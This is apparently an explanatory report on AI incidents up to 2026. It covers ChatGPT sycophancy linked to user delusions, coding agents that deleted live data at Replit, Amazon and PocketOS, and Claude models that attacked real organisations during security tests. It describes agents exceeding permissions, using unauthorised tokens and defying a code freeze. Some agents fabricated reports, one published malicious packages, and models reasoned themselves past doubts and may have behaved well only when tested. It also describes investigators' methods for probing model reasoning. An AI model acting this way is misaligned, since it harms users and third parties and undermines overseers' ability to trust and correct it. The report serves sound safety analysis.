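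OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all of the states' allegations may predate it. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

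Investigators have better evidence here than in Myanmar because they can read what the chatbot told the person who died. They still can't tell from a chat log what would have happened with a more candid chatbot, or with none. People in crisis often look for someone to talk to, so long conversations with ChatGPT may be a symptom of a crisis as well as a cause. One plaintiff, described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, already had bipolar disorder and intense delusions when he turned to ChatGPT. He alleges that it worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. ChatGPT could have made his condition much worse even if it didn't cause it.

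Even where ChatGPT contributed to a death, sycophancy may not have been the reason. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in the first twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The first two allegations fit sycophancy well, but the third might equally reflect a safeguard that failed to detect a dangerous request.

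### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often signs of serious distress appear in ChatGPT conversations. Platformer calculated the head counts below by applying OpenAI's percentages to more than 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
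| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures estimate how many people show such signs while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal, and they would be counted even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, or improved it. Improvement is possible, since one randomised trial found that a generative AI therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders.

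The estimates are also imprecise, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the signs are so rare. If 50 of 100,000 users show real signs of psychosis, a detector that finds 40 of them, misses 10, and wrongly flags 30 other users would report 70 people, or 0.07%. More than two in five of those reports would be false alarms, even though the detector classified 99.97% of the unaffected users correctly.

To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of it or didn't use it at all. OpenAI's A/B tests already provide part of this comparison, since they give different users different models. The company could check whether signs of psychosis were more common among people who received the more sycophantic version. A small test over a few days would probably include too few cases to give a clear answer. OpenAI would need a larger or longer test, but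 deliberately exposing people to a model it believed to be harmful would be unethical.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Researchers have run ethical experiments on milder outcomes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Across general requests for advice, the models did so about 48% more often than people who answered the same questions. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

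Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

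| Experiment | Belief in being in the right, after sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's stated author varied | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these effects. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the April update by showing that people can reward a model for advice that worsens their judgement.

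The size of the effect is harder to interpret. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the comparison chatbot in the live experiment was GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that sided with the user with one that sided against them, and the gap would probably have been smaller with a neutral chatbot. The experiments also measured intentions soon after a brief exchange, and the live one deliberately used fairly low-stakes conflicts.

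Experiments from 2025 on people's opinions had similar results. According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes after talking to a sycophantic AI, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

None of these experiments tested whether sycophancy can produce a delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Even this user can end up confident in a false belief. Requiring the chatbot to state only facts makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. For example, a chatbot could tell a user who suspects a conspiracy only the facts that fit the suspicion. The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a delusion, but it doesn't estimate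 how often this happens to real people, who may be more gullible than the ideal user or may stop listening.

The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using chatbots, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

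Moore and colleagues studied only people who had come to harm, with no comparison group, so the 80% figure doesn't establish that sycophancy caused the delusions. Chatbots may flatter contented users almost as often. But in the logs, the chatbots kept agreeing with users through long conversations in which a friend would probably have become alarmed.

### How newer models score

OpenAI later used a reward signal in post-training that targeted sycophancy directly, according to a note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). The company's published test results from October 2025 cover the broader question of whether ChatGPT responds well to people in distress. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders judged that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. On suicide and self-harm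 the score rose from 77% to 91%, and on emotional reliance from 50% to 97%.

Clinicians found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and chose the conversations. The 27% score also suggests that replacing GPT-4o with the first GPT-5 hadn't been enough. These tests don't measure whether a model takes the user's side in an ordinary quarrel, which it could still do after learning to handle obvious delusions well. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in GPT-5 too, but had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI has released several models since, so none of these results describes its current ones.

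### Why no hidden goal is needed

Training on approval is enough to explain what GPT-4o did. Either a habit of agreeing or a goal of getting a high score would have been enough to make it praise the lottery app. The model didn't need a plan that extended beyond the conversation or any intent to harm the user.

Scheming also doesn't explain the April update well. A schemer would have good reason to avoid attention, but the public noticed this model's flattery within days. The rollback's success is only weak evidence against scheming, because restoring the old weights would also have removed any hidden goal the update had introduced.

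Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied look more sinister. One user, who had repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot, asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into conversation after conversation. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The model could have been recruiting the user to keep a version of itself running, but a model trained to please would also have written the message, because the user asked for it. It would be more worrying if a chatbot sought this kind of help from users who had shown no interest, or kept asking after they objected, because neither would be likely to get a thumbs-up.

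## Coding agents that destroyed live data and services

Since 2025, several coding agents have deleted data that people relied on. The security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved (*Agent-Inflicted Damage*). Cyera sells protection against such damage, and we can't turn its count into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use. The best evidence comes from a few incidents that the people involved described in detail.

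### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent to show him any change before making it. But the agent still had access to the live database and deleted its contents, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

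The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". According to SFist (2025), Lemkin says it also fabricated reports and user data, and claimed that recovery was impossible. The technologist Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature and mentioned that it covered database changes. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

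### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon's public reply does not include the engineer's instruction or any explanation from the agent, so this case is harder to analyse than Replit's.

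Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts by default, but an Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

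Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Since the incident, it has required peer review for access to live systems.

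Amazon is right that a person in the same role could have caused the outage. The access settings explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to, since many engineers have permission to delete a live service and never do.

Peer review is a sensible remedy on either account, but a reviewer might approve a bad change if they trust the same faulty source as the agent. In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki (Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*).

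### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, is the fullest account of any of these incidents. On April 24, 2026, Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

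1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. It went looking for an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
3. It sent Railway one deletion command. The volume held live data, and Railway's system deleted it immediately, with no request for confirmation.

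When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. That rule was about git, a program for tracking versions of code, so it didn't strictly cover deleting a volume, but any competent engineer would have seen that the reason for it still applied.

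The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from the rental companies that were Crane's customers, and the companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

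Railway eventually recovered everything. In the company's post-mortem, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the site didn't make the right choice obvious.

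### Later losses

Similar incidents have continued with newer models. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cleared developer Bruno Lemos's live database and said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026). In September, Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds after a user told it to modify only a test copy. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after he asked it to renumber pages. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*).

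The worst loss may be the final cut of a Swedish reality competition show's entire upcoming season, which an agent reportedly deleted in October 2026 (Landymore (2026), *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had been working unsupervised on the production server weeks before the release, and the backups reportedly failed too (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). If those reports are accurate, the main difference from the Replit and PocketOS cases is that nobody had a working copy.

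### Why the agents did it

The deletion of 48,000 files is the clearest case of an agent misreading the state of a system. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to other locations. The agent therefore misjudged where the test copy ended, which is a capability error.

A misreading also explains part of the PocketOS deletion. The agent apparently thought the volume was used only for staging, which made the loss much larger. But this doesn't explain why the agent acted at all. Even if it had been right about the volume, nobody had asked it to delete it, and it did so with a token it should not have used.

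The freeze at Replit was hard to misunderstand, so the agent had either lost track of the instruction or acted against it. Agents can lose instructions in long sessions because the software around the model may cut or summarise earlier text. An instruction can also remain in the text but influence the next action less than, say, a new error message does. The PocketOS agent could quote its rules when Crane questioned it, which suggests that the rules were still available and that something outweighed them.

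Training may have given these agents a drive to finish their tasks. Reinforcement learning tends to reward completed tasks, and developers usually train agents in disposable environments, where deleting a broken component and starting again does no harm. An agent trained this way could learn to remove anything that blocks its task. This would fit Kiro's reported decision to recreate an environment and the PocketOS agent's search for a token, but nobody has traced either action to training.

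The agents' own explanations don't establish why they deleted data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises treating the details with caution, since some come from the chatbot. A model asked why it deleted a database will write a plausible answer, and "I panicked" is what a person might say. Rerunning the agent many times on a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time, would be more informative. An investigator could tell it which volume is live, repeat the rule just before the error appears, or tell it that stopping to report a problem counts as success. If only the last change stopped the deletions, a drive to finish the task would be the most likely cause.

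None of these explanations requires a hidden goal. Replit's agent is the hardest to interpret because it may have fabricated reports to hide what it had done or, like the relief valve agent, to make unfinished work look complete.

### How often agents do this in tests

OpenAI warned of the problem in the system card, or safety report, released with GPT-5.6. In agentic coding tests, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user hadn't asked for.

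OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when running without the safeguards used in its public release. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time. Sol's score is some evidence for a drive to finish, because the model may be unable to complete the test's tasks by permitted means. Isolating the effect would also require Sol's rate on similar tasks that it could easily complete.

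OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in realistic browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or making unauthorised transactions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The card cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

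An agent with a perfect test score may still cause rare disasters. In a hypothetical example, suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without a destructive act. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a company running 50,000 tasks a day would see about five destructive acts daily.

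Anthropic's results were similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but later found that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took them.

The Center for AI Safety describes OS-Harm, an independent benchmark that researchers at EPFL and Carnegie Mellon built from ordinary computer tasks such as handling email and writing code. The researchers altered each task to introduce one of three risks: a user who asks for something harmful, hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, or a situation in which the agent might pursue the wrong goal on its own. They score both harm and task completion, because an agent too weak to do anything would otherwise look safe. The center reports that leading agents often behaved harmfully even on these short tasks. But this finding covers all three risks, and only the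 third resembles what happened at Replit and PocketOS.

### The same act in a hospital, power grid or payment system

Crane's customers got through the weekend because they could reconstruct their bookings from other records, and a delay at a car rental desk rarely injures anyone. The following discussion is conjecture about settings where lost records could not be reconstructed and a delay would be more likely to injure someone.

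If an agent deleted a hospital's medication records, nurses might still need to know within the hour whether a patient had already received a blood thinner. Recovering every record two days later would be too late for that patient. Restoring a three-month-old backup might be worse than having no records, because the backup would list drugs that doctors had since stopped.

On a power grid, an agent might wipe the settings of protective relays, which disconnect faulty lines. Engineers could reload the settings from a backup, but a fault before then could destroy a transformer that takes more than a year to replace.

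In a payment system, other institutions act on each transfer, so if a bank restored last night's ledger, its records would no longer match theirs. PocketOS had this problem on a small scale. After Crane restored the old backup, the payment company Stripe was still billing his newest customers, but they were no longer in his database. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

Deletions get noticed, but *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) argues that an agent pursuing its assigned goal inside a bank could create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot and could compound as it kept working. Backups would help less than they do after a deletion, because they would contain the same vulnerabilities.

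### What is documented in critical infrastructure

There appear to be no public reports of an agent causing this kind of damage in a hospital or power grid. Agents do have some access in banking, where US banks have detected unvetted AI agents in customers' accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*).

The US Federal Aviation Administration is rolling out SMART, an $875 million AI system that helps predict air traffic problems. Officials denied that SMART had anything to do with the nationwide halt to flights in November 2026 (ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026)). Sources told CBS that an update to the air traffic control network had caused the halt, which lasted about five hours (CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026)).

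AI contributed to outages at several large American banks that month, though not through an agent's own actions. Bank of America's chief executive explained that AI tools had found so many security flaws that staff were rushing out repairs, and some of the repairs broke things (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*).

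People had approved those patches. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. If that's right, requiring more approvals would prevent little harm unless reviewers could also see what might break and had time to test the patch.

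## Claude's attacks on real systems during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It had far more evidence about why this happened than there is for the coding agents that deleted live databases, where much of the evidence comes from the agents' own explanations afterwards. Anthropic had complete transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and could rerun the models from any point in them.

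The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic runs to measure a model's hacking ability before releasing it. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information, called the flag. Anthropic switches off its products' usual safeguards, such as classifiers that block hacking, to measure everything the model can do. This is safe only if the test environment is sealed off from the outside world. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the environments, left them connected to the internet. Every prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and none specified which systems were off limits.

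Anthropic began checking its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and disclosed three incidents on July 30. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident that its search had missed, so it scanned about 481 million transcripts. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider scan found no other case as severe.

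### The four incidents

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It tried to reach the flag by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and waiting for its fictional target to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

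Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the correct target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and attacked that company instead. It did this in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded user records, deleted an account and copied users' chat histories, and it stopped only when it lost access.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it and reached the internet. After testing the internet at length, it concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, believing they were other contestants' targets, and got into one of them. When it eventually recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

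In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the test eight times during the run, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command. It also broke into an outside organisation's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic found this incident late and has investigated it less thoroughly than the others.

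### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, because the prompts had ruled out internet access. The company also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

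By August 31, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company was blaming two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. In September it withdrew the July view. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the sole basis of what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the models' behaviour to two failures:

- Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.
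- Biased reasoning is reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing.

Leaving the test environment connected to outside systems was an operational failure, and Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened in a sealed one. But the open connection explains only how the models could reach outsiders, not why they went ahead. Similarly, the permissions given to Amazon's Kiro don't explain why it deleted a live environment.

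The three models that Anthropic studied closely went wrong in different ways.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it see that the target was real? | It kept calling the internet simulated, despite strong evidence | Only late in the run | Yes |
| How did it justify going on? | Nothing it touched was real | The systems were other contestants' targets | The real company must be part of the exercise |
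| Did it stop by itself? | No | Yes, after breaking into one system | No |
| What stopped it in reruns? | An explicit statement that the system was live | Permission to quit, or a statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A clear statement that it had no authorisation |

Opus 4.7's case is mostly one of recklessness, because the model saw that the company was real and barely considered whether it had permission. The other two cases are harder to judge, because a model that sincerely thinks it is in a simulation may only have made a capability error.

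### Telling belief from rationalisation

Anthropic relied mainly on reading the models' reasoning. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". In its next step, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. It never seriously reconsidered this. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

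Reasoning like this may leave out what drove the decision, so Anthropic looked for ways to check it. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way in the original run. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was testing the internet.

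Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. The copies were answering a direct question, and they hadn't read a prompt ruling out internet access. Such a prompt is a good reason to doubt signs of a real connection, but that doubt should fade as evidence builds up. In an invented example, a model starts by giving the internet a 1% chance of being real, and each thing it sees is twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. Ten independent observations would move the odds from 1:99 to 1,024:99, or a probability of 91%. Actual observations are not independent, because a good simulation would fake many of them together. Still, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and ended up more confident that everything was simulated than it had been near the start.

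Investigators found this change by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question and recording the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, it acknowledged this in almost none. When it conceded some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took the concession back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

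Opus 4.7 was easier to persuade. It claimed to have authorisation in 75% of answers, but when the investigators asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The internal research model admitted at least some bias whenever the investigators suggested it was biased.

The weakness of this method is that a question's wording affects the answer. A pointed question can also make a model consider something that had played no part in its decision. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when it was told its reply would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. It may have held back concerns from its operators, or it may merely respond to suggestive phrasing.

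Resampling tests a model's behavior instead of relying on its statements. Investigators return to a point in the transcript, change the evidence and rerun the model many times. When they added signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way. This is the best evidence that the belief in a simulation wasn't what made the attack seem acceptable. If it had been, weakening the belief should have made attacks less common.

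But the belief did affect what Mythos 5 did. When the investigators added a line stating flatly that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt about whether the system was real as permission to continue.

An instruction to touch only the systems named in the task was also less effective once Mythos 5 had continued working for a few turns. It stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next move, but in only 40% when three turns had passed. This may be relevant to the Replit agent's breach of its code freeze.

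Resampling also undermined the most hopeful part of the July account. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 400 actions about 90% of the time. If the same disposition persisted throughout a run, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

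Edited transcripts are also imperfect evidence. A Claude model has to invent the outside systems' responses, and the model under study starts with a long record of its own bad behaviour, which may encourage more.

Finally, Anthropic examined the models' internal activations with a tool that translates them into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translations indicated that it was real. In about 4% of the answers where the model called its actions harmless, the translations contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". However, the tool can produce false translations, and the phrase might only describe the text, since the model was writing a justification. Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive.

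### Independent evidence

Anthropic was investigating its own product, so outside checks matter. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on these incidents yet. The most detailed independent evidence is about a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

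In July 2026, UK AISI ran hacking tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that the incident caused no real-world harm.

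*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used a version of resampling to study that run. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The AISI team edited this summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As the edits accumulated, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. Even after the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

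The AISI team also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools and inferred that its maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did. Limited capability alone does not easily explain either finding.

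### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic and AISI each built simulated tests to measure how common this behaviour is. Anthropic gave models a hacking task that they could complete only by going outside its stated scope. It then counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Across 100 scenarios, AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

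| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 looks unusually bad on both tests. The evidence that Claude models are steadily improving is weaker, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% on Anthropic's test, lower than either of the newest models in the table. The absolute rates are also uncertain. In Anthropic's test, another AI model plays the outside world and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had first stated that the systems or people were fake, which was true in this test.

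The near-zero rates in AISI's test have a different weakness, because the newer Claude models may have recognised the test and may have behaved well for that reason. They raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real improvement. They also found that when Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

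### The search for causes in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. An automated classifier flagged mild forms of this reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five recent models. In the most common form, the model decided that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check for it. The rates did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding this reasoning.

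A rarer pattern looks more like the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, and the model invented data or guessed passwords instead. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they're unsure. This would explain why Mythos 5 leaned towards that assumption, but not why it was so much worse than other models with similar training.

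Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some of its training tasks. These were early versions of tasks blocked by a real obstacle, and they rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o when it trusted users' ratings over its testers' unease.

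Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased, this copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. The experiment used a broader set of tasks than Anthropic had removed, so it doesn't show that keeping the removed tasks would have prevented the attack.

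### Milder actions on real websites

Claude models have also misbehaved online in less aggressive tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

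In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

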